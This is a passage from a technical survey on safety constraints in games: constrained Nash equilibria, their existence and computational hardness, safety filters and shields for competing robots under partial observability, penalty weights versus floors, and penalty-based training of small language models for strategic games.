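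Altman and Shwartz's result covers only games with finitely many states and actions. The 2021 paper extended it to general state spaces, for games in which each player's action contributes additively to payoffs and transitions. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, dropped the additivity requirement and covered undiscounted rewards, provided that the expected time to reach a state with no further rewards is bounded. They also note that dynamic programming, which solves such games one decision at a time, generally fails once there are constraints. All these results assume some version of Slater's condition.

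### What Slater's condition does

When only the restricted player has a floor, Slater's condition requires that for every opponent strategy y, some strategy x°, which may depend on y, satisfies the strict inequality x°ᵀBy > θ. The following proof that an equilibrium exists assumes this condition and uses sequence-form strategies.

1. For each y, the safe set F(y) is nonempty by Slater's condition, and convex because the side payoff is linear in x. The best safe replies to y also form a nonempty convex set.
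2. A constrained equilibrium is a pair in which each strategy is a best permitted reply to the other. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a pair if best replies survive limits. That is, if opponent strategies yₙ approach y and best safe replies xₙ to them approach x, then x must be a best safe reply to y.
3. The limit x is safe against y, because xₙᵀByₙ ≥ θ for every n and the side payoff is continuous.
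4. It remains to show that x earns at least as much against y as any other z in F(y). The difficulty is that z may meet the floor exactly against y but miss it against every yₙ. In that case, xₙ being the best safe reply to yₙ reveals nothing about z.
5. Slater's condition solves this by mixing a little of x° into z. The mixture z_ε = (1 − ε)z + εx° has a side payoff strictly above θ against y, so it is also safe against yₙ once yₙ is close enough to y. Hence xₙᵀAyₙ ≥ z_εᵀAyₙ. Letting n grow and then ε shrink gives xᵀAy ≥ zᵀAy.

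The opponent's own replies need no such argument, since its strategy set never changes.

Without the strict inequality, a player's safe set can change abruptly when the other player's choice changes slightly. Jordan and Kamgarpour illustrate this with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1, subject to (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) ≥ 0. If x₂ is exactly ½, player 1 may choose any number in that range. If x₂ is slightly higher, player 1 must choose at least ½, and if it is slightly lower, at most ½.

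The running example has the same shape when the floor is 2/3, since the side payoff minus 2/3 equals −1.5(p − 1/3)(s − 1/3). With the original main payoffs there is still an equilibrium, at p = 1/3 against column 1. Suppose instead that the main payoffs are

A = [[3, 4], [1, 0]].

Row 1 always gives the restricted player a higher payoff, so that player wants p, the probability of row 1, to be as high as the floor allows. The highest allowed p is 1 when s, the probability of column 1, is at most 1/3, and it is 1/3 when s is higher. The opponent prefers column 1 when p is above 1/2 and column 2 when p is below 1/2. If p = 1, the opponent plays column 1, and the restricted player must lower p to 1/3. The opponent then switches to column 2, and the restricted player raises p back to 1. No pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, even though p = 1/3 meets the floor against every opponent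 strategy.

Lowering the floor to 0.65 restores Slater's condition. The highest safe p then falls continuously from 1 at s = 0.35 to 0.35 at s = 1. At s = 0.4 it equals ½, where the opponent is indifferent between the columns, so p = ½ and s = 0.4 form an equilibrium.

Slater's condition also limits how high the floor can be. Against every opposing strategy y, the restricted player must be able to get a side payoff above θ. By the minimax theorem, this means that the value of the game with payoff matrix B exceeds θ, so a worst-case strategy could also meet any floor the existence proof covers. A coupled floor may reduce the player's main payoff less than a worst-case floor does, but the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium for floors higher than a worst-case strategy could meet.

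### A game with no equilibrium

The next example keeps the original main payoffs but replaces B with the identity matrix and sets the floor to 0.7. The side payoff is the probability that the row and column numbers match, so the restricted player must match at least 70 percent of the time. Many strategy pairs meet this floor, such as row 1 with column 1.

None of them is an equilibrium, because the restricted player has to match an opponent who gains by avoiding a match. If p is below 0.4, the opponent plays column 1 and the probability of a match is p, which is too low. If p is above 0.4, the opponent plays column 2 and the probability is 1 − p, which is less than 0.6. At p = 0.4 the opponent is indifferent, but the probability is 0.6 − 0.2s, which is at most 0.6.

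The value of the identity matrix as a game is 0.5, so Slater's condition fails for any floor of 0.5 or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a constrained equilibrium to exist. The unrestricted equilibrium gives a match 52 percent of the time, so it remains an equilibrium under any floor up to 0.52. Above 0.52, this game has no constrained equilibrium.

Jordan and Kamgarpour give a starker example. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each wants their own to be as low as possible, but each player's constraint requires the other's number to be at least 0.5. Whenever both constraints hold, either player can gain by choosing 0, because this violates only the other player's constraint.

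If the floor of 0.7 in the matching game bound both players, equilibria would exist. In one of them, the restricted player always plays row 1 and the opponent plays column 1 with probability 0.7. The main payoff is then 1.1, far above the unrestricted value of 0.2, because the floor stops the opponent from playing column 2 more often. This favors the restricted player, but it depends on the opponent accepting the floor as a constraint on its own play.

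### Computing a constrained equilibrium

An equilibrium can be hard to find even when one exists. For two classes of constrained Markov games, Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, write each player's best safe reply as a linear program. They then combine these programs and their duals into one minimisation problem whose global minima correspond to the equilibria. This problem is not convex, so an ordinary solver may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. For some zero-sum games it reduces to a linear program, but only when the floors do not depend on the other player's strategy.

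*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just the method. If the two players have different coupled constraints, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game with a bilinear payoff such as xᵀAy is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

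The hardness construction needs only one player's constraints to depend on the other's choice. One player chooses freely, and the constraints force the other to copy that choice entry by entry. With this copying, a bilinear payoff can encode a hard problem that it could not otherwise express. The copying takes many constraints, so the result does not show that a game with a single floor is equally hard. The problem is tractable when the players share constraints that define a convex region.

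### Choosing among ordinary equilibria

A milder approach is to leave the strategies unrestricted and look for an ordinary equilibrium whose side payoff meets the floor. In a two-player zero-sum game, this does not reduce the main payoff, because all equilibria have the same value.

Suppose we add a third row to the running example, with the same main payoffs as row 2 (−1 and 1) but a side payoff of 1 in both columns. The restricted player must still play row 1 with probability 0.4, but it can split the other 0.6 between rows 2 and 3 in any proportion. Against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, the side payoff ranges from 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the split. Meeting a floor of 0.8 requires playing row 3 with probability at least 0.47, but the main payoff stays at 0.2.

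In larger games, a linear program can make the choice. A designer first solves the game for its value v and an equilibrium strategy y* of the opponent, and then solves

maximise xᵀBy* over x and r
subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0,
Fᵀr ≤ Aᵀx,
fᵀr ≥ v.

The constraints keep x among the strategies that guarantee v. (Here F is again the matrix that describes the opponent's strategies, not the safe set.) If the result is at least θ, the pair (x, y*) meets the floor. If the opponent has several equilibrium strategies, the program can use the worst of them. These strategies also form a set defined by linear constraints, so the duality argument for worst-case floors still applies.

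Choosing both players' strategies to maximise the side payoff is a different problem, because x and y are then both unknown in the product xᵀBy. If A is zero everywhere, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and the task is to find the best plan for two teammates who cannot share what they see, which is NP-hard in general.

Learning algorithms also select an equilibrium, usually without regard to the side payoff. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) studies methods that penalise each player for moving away from a reference strategy. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with a jack with any probability from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium. With a uniformly random reference, learning settled on a probability of 0.183. When the reference started at a chosen equilibrium, learning ended close to that equilibrium, with an average error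 of 0.007 across five small games and almost no exploitability.

The steering was less reliable near the edge of one game's equilibrium set, where requesting 0.32 produced about 0.186. The result was still an equilibrium, but not the requested one. A designer using this method should therefore check the side payoff after training, because low exploitability does not show that the floor holds.

Selection works only if some equilibrium meets the floor. In the original running example, the only equilibrium has a side payoff of 0.66, so selection fails when the floor is 0.67.

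With more players, even deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists is very hard. In *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) call this the threshold problem, which is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium where some weighted sum of the players' payoffs reaches a given level. A floor on a side payoff fits this form if the game includes a dummy player who receives that payoff and never moves. They prove that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete for Nash equilibria in multiplayer extensive-form games.

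The class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce efficiently to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A complete problem for ∃ℝ is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

Cheval and colleagues place the threshold problem in this class by treating each move probability as an unknown. The chance of reaching a leaf is a product of these unknowns, so expected payoffs are polynomials. Further inequalities require that no player gain by deviating and that the weighted sum reach the threshold. The usual NP approach of guessing a solution and checking it does not work directly, because with three or more players the only equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities.

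A mediator that recommends moves can make the problem easier or harder, depending on when players see its recommendations. The threshold problem is NP-complete if the mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the relevant decision, and PSPACE-hard if it gives each player a complete strategy at the start.

### When the opponent deviates

The main objection to both approaches is that the floor holds only if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, acknowledge that players who choose independently could break the constraints in combination, but they set the problem aside. Their solution concept uses a mediator and limits the joint distribution of moves. A solution exists whenever the permitted distributions form a nonempty, closed and convex set, but only because a player may not deviate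 in a way that breaks the shared constraints.

The objection is often decisive when the opponent is an adversary. At (0.4, 0.4), the opponent can break the floor without lowering its own payoff. At (0.4, 0.5), the floor has no margin, so any increase in s breaks it. The floor at (0.35, 1) holds under any deviation, but only because that point is also the worst-case solution.

The objection is weaker when the opponent loses a lot by deviating. In the earlier variant where the opponent always prefers column 1, the restricted player lost 0.30 of each payoff under a worst-case floor. Under a coupled floor it loses nothing, because it can always play row 2. To break the floor, the opponent would have to play column 2 more than 70 percent of the time and lose an extra 2 each time, which is more than 1.4 per game on average.

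A designer can calculate this margin in any two-player game. For a fixed x, a linear program in y gives the smallest loss the opponent must accept to bring the side payoff down to θ. At (0.4, 0.4) the margin is zero. A large margin makes the coupled floor credible against an opponent who cares only about the main payoff, but it does not protect against one who is willing to accept a loss to do harm.

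## Safety enforced at every decision

Every floor so far applies to an average, so a player can offset a disaster in one play with good results in others. That may be acceptable for missed returns to base, but not for a fall that destroys the robot. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that a limit on expected damage can allow rare catastrophes. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, so the player must check every move before making it.

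### Limits at single information sets

A mild way to control individual moves is to limit their probabilities. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, solve games with linear constraints on the move probabilities at each information set. They mainly wanted each player to make every move occasionally, as if by mistake, because an equilibrium strategy may play badly in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. The same method can also be used for safety, by capping the probability of a dangerous move.

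Ordinary CFR keeps a running regret for each move at an information set. If the limits are linear, the permitted mixtures form a flat-sided set with finitely many corners, and the algorithm keeps a regret for each corner instead. After each round, it calculates how much better each corner would have done than the current mixture, adds the difference to that corner's total, and resets negative totals to zero. The next mixture weights the corners in proportion to their totals.

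In the running example, the worst-case floor of 0.65 permits p from 0.30 to 0.35, so the corners are 0.30 and 0.35. If the player starts at 0.325 and the opponent plays column 1, only the corner at 0.35 gains positive regret, and the player moves straight there. Any mixture of permitted corners is also permitted, so this algorithm, unlike Constrained CFR, never leaves the safe set while it learns.

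After T rounds, the player's average regret is at most

Δ_u · N · √c / √T,

where Δ_u is the range of the main payoff, N is the number of the player's information sets and c is the largest number of corners at any of them. If the limits only set a minimum probability for each move, there are as many corners as moves, and the bound is the same as for ordinary CFR. More complicated limits can create many more corners, which makes the method slower.

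Farina and colleagues tested minimum probabilities from 0.001 to 0.1 in Leduc Hold'em and in a ten-card version of it. The algorithm converged about as fast as CFR+ without minimums, until the minimums prevented further progress. In the ten-card game, the largest regret at any single information set was about a hundred times smaller than without minimums. Minimums between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. For safety, a designer would have to exempt fatal moves from the minimums, since otherwise the player must sometimes make them.

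Separate limits at each decision cannot express a floor on a whole-game average. Suppose a player faces two decisions in every game, makes a risky move at them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and may average at most 0.5 risky moves per game. The condition q₁ + q₂ ≤ 0.5 allows both (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Separate caps on q₁ and q₂ that allow both pairs must also allow (0.5, 0.5), which averages twice the permitted number of risky moves. Caps of 0.25 each keep the average within the limit but exclude both pairs.

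A separate cap also ignores how often a decision comes up. A risky move at a decision that arises in one game in a thousand uses very little of the budget, but the cap is the same as if the decision arose in every game. Limits that connect several decisions require the whole-strategy approach of Davis and colleagues or a linear program.

### Removing unsafe moves

If a fatal move must never happen, the cap on its probability has to be zero, which removes the move from the game. Even with a cap of 1 percent, a player who uses the full allowance and faces the decision 100 times has a 63 percent chance of making the move at least once.

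It can be hard to tell which moves to remove, because a move may make disaster unavoidable long before the disaster happens. For example, if a robot is running at full speed towards the edge of a field and needs two metres to stop, it can no longer avoid leaving the field once it is one metre from the edge.

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a player proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, apply filters to games between two robots, in a method they call S2C. A robot that violates a safety condition loses at once. Their theory rests on three definitions for each player i:

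- The robust invariant set Ωᵢ is the largest set of non-failure states in which player i can remain forever, whatever the opponent does.
- The safe action set at a state s in Ωᵢ contains every action a that keeps the game in Ωᵢ with certainty: Aᵢ(s) = {a : P(Ωᵢ | s, a, a′) = 1 for every opponent action a′}.
- A perfect filter φᵢ turns every unsafe proposal into an action from Aᵢ(s) and leaves every safe proposal unchanged.

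In a finite game, a designer can find Ωᵢ by elimination. The search starts with all states that are not failures, removes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats the removal until no such states remain. In the example above, it first removes the states just before the edge, then the states from which the robot can't avoid reaching them.

In the running example, suppose a side payoff of zero is a catastrophe. A perfect filter always replaces row 1 with row 2, which lowers the main payoff to −1 against column 1. But always playing row 2 fails the worst-case floor of 0.65, so avoiding a catastrophe every time doesn't guarantee an acceptable average.

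### Why perfect filters preserve equilibrium

S2C makes the filters part of the game. In the filtered game, each player may propose any action, but the state changes according to the filtered actions φ₁(s, a₁) and φ₂(s, a₂). Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game, played through the same filters, is an equilibrium of the original game when both players may use only safe policies. The proof is short:

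1. Take an equilibrium of the filtered game. Running its two policies through the filters gives two safe policies, which produce the same play and the same payoffs in the original game.
2. Suppose one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy while the opponent stayed put.
3. A perfect filter leaves every action of that new policy unchanged. The player could therefore propose the same actions in the filtered game and get the same improvement there.
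4. But no player can improve on an equilibrium of the filtered game, so no such policy exists.

Step 3 fails if the filter also blocks some safe actions, because the better policy may be unavailable in the filtered game. If the filter lets unsafe actions through, the policies in step 1 may be unsafe.

The practical benefit is that training can focus on winning. Oh and colleagues had already proved the single-player version, in which the best policy under a perfect filter earns as much as the best safe policy. Both results compare the filtered player's policy only with other safe policies.

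### The touchdown game

Wu and colleagues tested S2C on a simulated game between two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3.0 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When the robots collide, the one closing in faster is at fault.

Computing Ωᵢ exactly is infeasible for robots with twelve leg joints each, so S2C learns an approximate filter. It trains a fallback policy to keep the robot safe, an adversary to make the robot fail, and a critic to estimate whether an action is safe. The filter searches for the closest action to the proposed one that the critic rates as safe, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The robots then learn to win by playing against each other and against older versions of themselves, with the filter always on.

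The comparison covered four other training methods. One ends a training game as soon as a violation occurs, another subtracts a penalty, and two (constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method) set a limit on expected violations. Wu and colleagues ran each with and without S2C's filter at deployment, which gave eight baselines. They trained every method five times and played 3,900 games per pairing, or 31,200 per method. They also ran a second tournament in which one robot attacked a line and the other defended it until time ran out.

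| Method | Touchdown: wins | Touchdown: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early ending | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Early ending, filtered | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Penalty, filtered | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
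| Constrained policy optimisation, filtered | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Lagrangian, filtered | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |

In the touchdown game, S2C had an Elo rating of 139, and the runner-up, the filtered penalty method, had 37. That gap gives S2C an expected score of about 64 percent against the runner-up. Wu and colleagues also measured empirical exploitability, the margin of wins over losses that a method's strongest opponent in the tournament achieved against it. S2C's was 0.11, and the baselines' were between 0.54 and 0.75. Nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat S2C, so its true exploitability could be higher.

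In the touchdown game, adding the filter only at deployment made the baselines up to 22.4 percentage points safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that a policy has to train with its filter, because otherwise it keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides. The attack-and-defence results are even stronger evidence, because in that game the filter cut the early-ending method's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 percent without making it any safer.

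S2C still violated a safety condition in one touchdown game in ten, so the theorem does not cover its learned filter. Some of these violations may be collisions that the opponent caused, because the measure depends on the distance between the robots. By the standard of the earlier sections, S2C met a floor of about 0.90 on the probability of a safe game, averaged over these opponents. This is a useful result, but filters are meant to prevent every failure.

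Oh and colleagues reached zero violations in two simulated driving tasks. Before allowing an action, their filter simulates the action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and checks that the car can still stop safely. A second filter, which relied only on a learned safety score, let some violations through. The difference suggests that a filter works best when there is a known safe state to return to, such as being parked among fixed obstacles. A robot facing a moving opponent may have no such state.

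In the hardware tests, each method controlled a real robot against a human for ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. S2C scored in seven attacking trials and defended successfully in seven, staying safe in eight attacking and nine defending trials. The early-ending method, the best baseline, succeeded in five attacking and six defending trials and stayed safe in six and eight. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Constrained policy optimisation was unsafe in every attacking trial. It was safe in every defending trial, but it moved around passively and never stopped the human.

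The human reached higher peak speeds against S2C than against any other method, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that S2C faced tougher play. They left the filtered baselines out of these tests, so the hardware results can't separate the effect of the filter from that of training with it.

### Where the theorem stops applying

Wu and colleagues say that guarantees for imperfect filters remain an open question. They also assume that exactly one player is at fault for every joint violation, because the game would no longer be zero-sum if a collision made both robots lose. The rule about closing speed settles who loses, but under the formal definition a collision is still a safety failure for both robots. On a small field, an equally fast opponent willing to lose may be able to force a collision from any starting position. Ωᵢ would then be empty, and the theorem would guarantee nothing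 about the game.

The theorem also assumes that the opponent plays safely. Suppose safe play gives both sides an even chance, but a player who sprints recklessly wins 90 percent of the time and otherwise falls and loses. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a reckless opponent averages 0.8 instead of 0. A perfect filter still keeps the other player safe, but that player loses nine games in ten. S2C had low exploitability in a tournament that included unfiltered opponents, which is encouraging, but those opponents had not learned to take risks against S2C in particular.

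Finally, the filter takes the full state of the game as its input. In a game with hidden information, the player doesn't know that state.

### When the player cannot see the danger

Suppose a hazard lies behind either the left door or the right door, and the player cannot tell which. The player's information set has two positions:

| Position | Safe moves |
|---|---|
| Hazard on the left | right, wait |
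| Hazard on the right | left, wait |

The player must choose in the same way in both positions, so a move is safe only if it is safe in both. Waiting is the only such move. If choosing the clear door pays 1 and every other outcome pays 0, a player who could see the hazard would always earn 1, while this player earns 0.

If waiting is impossible, the information set contains no safe move, even though each position in it has one. The player must then avoid the whole information set, so any earlier move that could lead there is also unsafe. Hidden information at one point can therefore rule out moves much earlier in the game.

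Whether an action is safe does not depend on how likely each position is. Going left is unsafe even if the hazard is there in only one game in a thousand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to build shields, which block unsafe actions much as filters do. A shield tracks the set of states the player could be in and allows an action only if the player can remain safe from every set that might result. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

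Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) show in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* that if a player can win without knowing which state in a set the game is in, the player can also win after ruling out some of those states. Less knowledge can therefore never enlarge the safe set. They also note that randomising does not help a player who must avoid failure with certainty, because every move the player might draw has to be safe.

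*Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) defines the counterpart of Ωᵢ as the largest collection of beliefs (sets of possible states) within which a player can stay safe, together with the actions allowed at each belief. The number of beliefs makes this collection hard to compute, since even twenty states have more than a million nonempty subsets. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, note that computing a shield is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can handle every case in polynomial time. They divided an environment into regions with a separate shield for each, which let them handle environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

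The S2C proof still works under hidden information if the filter uses only what its player knows, since safe policies again pass through unchanged. A filter with access to the hidden state would break the proof. In the door example, such a filter could let the player go left when the left door is clear and send it right otherwise. The player would then earn 1 every time, which no strategy based on its own information can achieve.

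Uncertainty need not rule out useful play, however. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot heading for a wall with doors at altitudes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. A beacon reports the robot's altitude once, with an error of exactly 1 in an unknown direction. If the reading is 1.5, the robot is at 0.5 or 2.5, and both altitudes lead through a door. The robot can therefore remember the reading, update it after each move, and steer to bring the updated reading towards 1.5, without learning its true altitude.

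This works only because the robot keeps track of exactly two possibilities. If it stored only that its altitude was somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5, it could not rule out hitting the wall between the doors. Pan and colleagues' program automatically finds suitable information to store. It solved 29 of 30 test problems, with a median time of 15.6 seconds.

### The gap between certainty and a high average

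Safety at every decision is the extreme case of a worst-case floor, where the side payoff is 1 for a game without a failure and 0 otherwise, and θ is 1. Since the opponent may steer towards any failure, the restricted player must give probability zero to every sequence of its own moves that could end in one. In a finite game tree, one backward pass finds the moves to remove, and ordinary CFR can solve the remaining game. The exponential running time arises when a short description of the game defines an enormous tree.

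A floor slightly below 1 can let the player earn much more than a floor of 1. In the example with the doors, suppose chance puts the hazard on the left in 20 percent of games. With a floor of 1, the player must always wait and earns nothing. With a floor of 0.9, the player can go left half the time and wait otherwise, which fails in 10 percent of games and earns 0.4. With a floor of 0.8, the player can always go left and earns 0.8.

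Because the patroller's moves sometimes fail, a filter that required certainty of safety would have to keep the patroller at home.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) takes an intermediate position and requires a whole mission to be free of failure with probability at least 1 − δ. This is much stronger than requiring the same probability at each moment. If the chance of failure is 1 percent at each of 100 moments, every mission could still fail once, with the failures spread evenly across the moments.

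Another compromise is to ignore unlikely explanations of the opponent's behaviour. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a simulated car that cannot tell whether a person crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, who may move up to four times as fast. Once one explanation seems improbable enough, the filter stops guarding against it, which gives the car more freedom. But safety now depends on the car's inference, and Hu's method certifies it only with high probability. In the simulation, an opponent trained to cause collisions learned to move so that the car kept giving the two explanations nearly equal probability.

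## Penalties and probabilistic opponents in place of a floor

Hu's simulated car ignored improbable explanations, but it still had to meet a standard. Two softer approaches drop that requirement. One subtracts a penalty for harm from the player's payoff, so the player can cause harm when the gain outweighs the penalty. The other assumes the opponent is hostile only with some probability and optimizes the player's average result.

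### A price on harm

If λ is the price of one unit of side payoff, the player chooses x to maximise

min over y of xᵀAy + λ · min over y of xᵀBy.

Unlike a floor, a penalty rewards every improvement at the same rate, which suits harms that add up and can be compensated, such as lost fares. It also spreads caution efficiently over many decisions. If a company runs a hundred patrols and cares about their total damage, a separate floor for each patrol imposes the same standard on every route, however much main payoff safety requires there. With a common penalty of λ per unit of damage, each patrol reduces damage until avoiding another unit would mean giving up more than λ of main payoff, so the company gives up as little main payoff as possible for the total damage that results. Finally, a penalty always leaves the player a permitted strategy, whereas a worst-case floor above 2/3 leaves none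 in the running example.

Prices and floors are linked by the kind of Lagrangian that Constrained CFR uses. Once λ is fixed, the floor adds only a constant, −λθ, so the player is again maximising the weighted sum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state that for convex problems, if the weights equal the Lagrange multipliers, the best strategy under the constraints is also optimal for the weighted sum. Even so, a price cannot always replace a floor, because the designer usually learns the right price only by solving the problem with the floor, and other strategies may be equally good at that price.

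### Why no weight picks out the floor

Both problems show up in the running example. The best p always lies among the Pareto-optimal security strategies, which run from 1/3 to 0.4. In that range, raising p by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the worst-case main payoff and takes 0.01 from the worst-case side payoff. The best choice therefore jumps at λ = 3, as it did with the penalty on row 1:

| Weight λ | Best p | Guaranteed main payoff | Guaranteed side payoff |
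|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Exactly 3 | anything from 1/3 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.667 |
| Above 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.667 |

The best strategy under a floor of 0.65 is p = 0.35, which appears only among the tied strategies. The multiplier for that floor is 3, but it is also 3 for floors of 0.61 and 0.66, so one cannot tell from the weight which floor the designer wants.

If the designer also subtracts p²/2, the objective curves slightly, which breaks the tie and makes the best p change smoothly with λ. This doesn't help much, because the best p is 0.4 at λ = 2.60 and 1/3 at λ = 2.67. The weights for all floors from 0.60 to 2/3 therefore lie within a range of 0.07.

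The same thing happens without an opponent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and as much of the rest as possible at a central point. Each step at the centre earns 1, and each step in a monitored region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the centre, which is the most the rules of movement allow. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same.

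Their explanation rests on the fact that constraints can make randomising necessary, which also hampered double-oracle methods. A weighted sum has no constraints, so a randomised policy can at best tie with the best deterministic one. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the correct weights solve the problem the "scalarization fallacy", but notes an exception for extreme thresholds, where one reward dominates. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep adjusting the weights while the agent acts, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time.

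In practice, the main difficulty is usually finding a good weight. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because a weight has no simple relation to the level it produces. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. When they learned the weight during training instead, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

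Neural networks add a further difficulty because their training problems are usually not convex. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. But with any fixed weight on sin x, the minimum is at 0 or π/2, so no weight makes arcsin ε a minimiser, even a tied one.

They also object that weights make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. In the running example, lowering the weight from 3.1 to 2.9 reduces the guaranteed side payoff to 0.60, as does lowering the floor from 0.65 to 0.60. Lowering the floor is a visible change of policy, but lowering the weight looks like routine tuning.

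### Adding the penalty to the payoff matrix

The weighted objective above keeps the two worst cases separate. It is simpler to add λB to the payoff matrix A and solve the result as an ordinary zero-sum game, but this can backfire badly. With λ = 2, the combined matrix is

A + 2B = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

and the restricted player's best strategy is p = 0.5. That lowers the guaranteed side payoff to 0.50, compared with 0.60 when there is no penalty at all. The player is now protecting the sum of the two payoffs, and a high main payoff can cover for a low side payoff. As λ approaches 3, p rises all the way to 1. The guaranteed side payoff reaches 0.65 only when λ is at least 10. By then p is between 0.30 and 1/3, and the guaranteed main payoff is below zero.

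The combined game also assumes that the opponent wants to lower the side payoff. If the opponent cares only about A, the penalty fails in a different way. For any λ below 3, the restricted player still plays p = 0.4 in equilibrium, because only that value leaves the opponent indifferent between the columns. The penalty changes the opponent's strategy instead. At λ = 2, the opponent plays column 1 50 percent of the time instead of 40, and the side payoff falls from 0.66 without a penalty to 0.65. This is one of the equilibria under a coupled floor of 0.65, so the penalty does reproduce a floor here, but it does so by lowering the side payoff.

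### Penalties for language models that play games

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, use penalties to train language models that negotiate, bid and play cards in text. Their method, SEPO, maximises

u − λₑ·e − λ_c·c − λₓ·x,

where u is the model's average payoff against a set of training opponents. The other three terms are

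- e, called exploitability, which is the average advantage that a set of hostile opponents gains over the model
- c, the rate at which the model joins in harmful coordination with a willing partner
- x, the harm to outsiders, such as inefficient allocation in an auction.

The weights are 2.4, 1.0 and 1.8 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In Kuhn poker they are 1.5, 0 and 0, because the two players have opposed interests and so nothing to gain by colluding.

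Arumugam and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B, first on games by scripted experts and then with SEPO. The five games were the prisoner's dilemma, a repeated auction, two kinds of negotiation and Kuhn poker. In Kuhn poker the results were:

| Model and stage | Payoff per hand | Measured exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | −0.256 | 0.211 |
| Gemma, after expert games | 0.000 | 0.000 |
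| Gemma, end of SEPO | 0.249 | 0.000 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.033 | 0.705 |
| Qwen, after expert games | −0.113 | 0.347 |
| Qwen, SEPO step 75 | −0.267 | 0.000 |
| Qwen, end of SEPO | 0.031 | 0.847 |

Gemma's exploitability reached zero before SEPO began, so SEPO accounts only for the higher payoff. Qwen's reached zero at step 75 but ended at 0.847, higher than before any training. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting too far from its starting point, and advise checking exploitability throughout training instead of trusting the last checkpoint. Qwen's final version also has a worse combined score than the step-75 version, so the collapse was a failure of training and not a trade-off rewarded by the score's weights.

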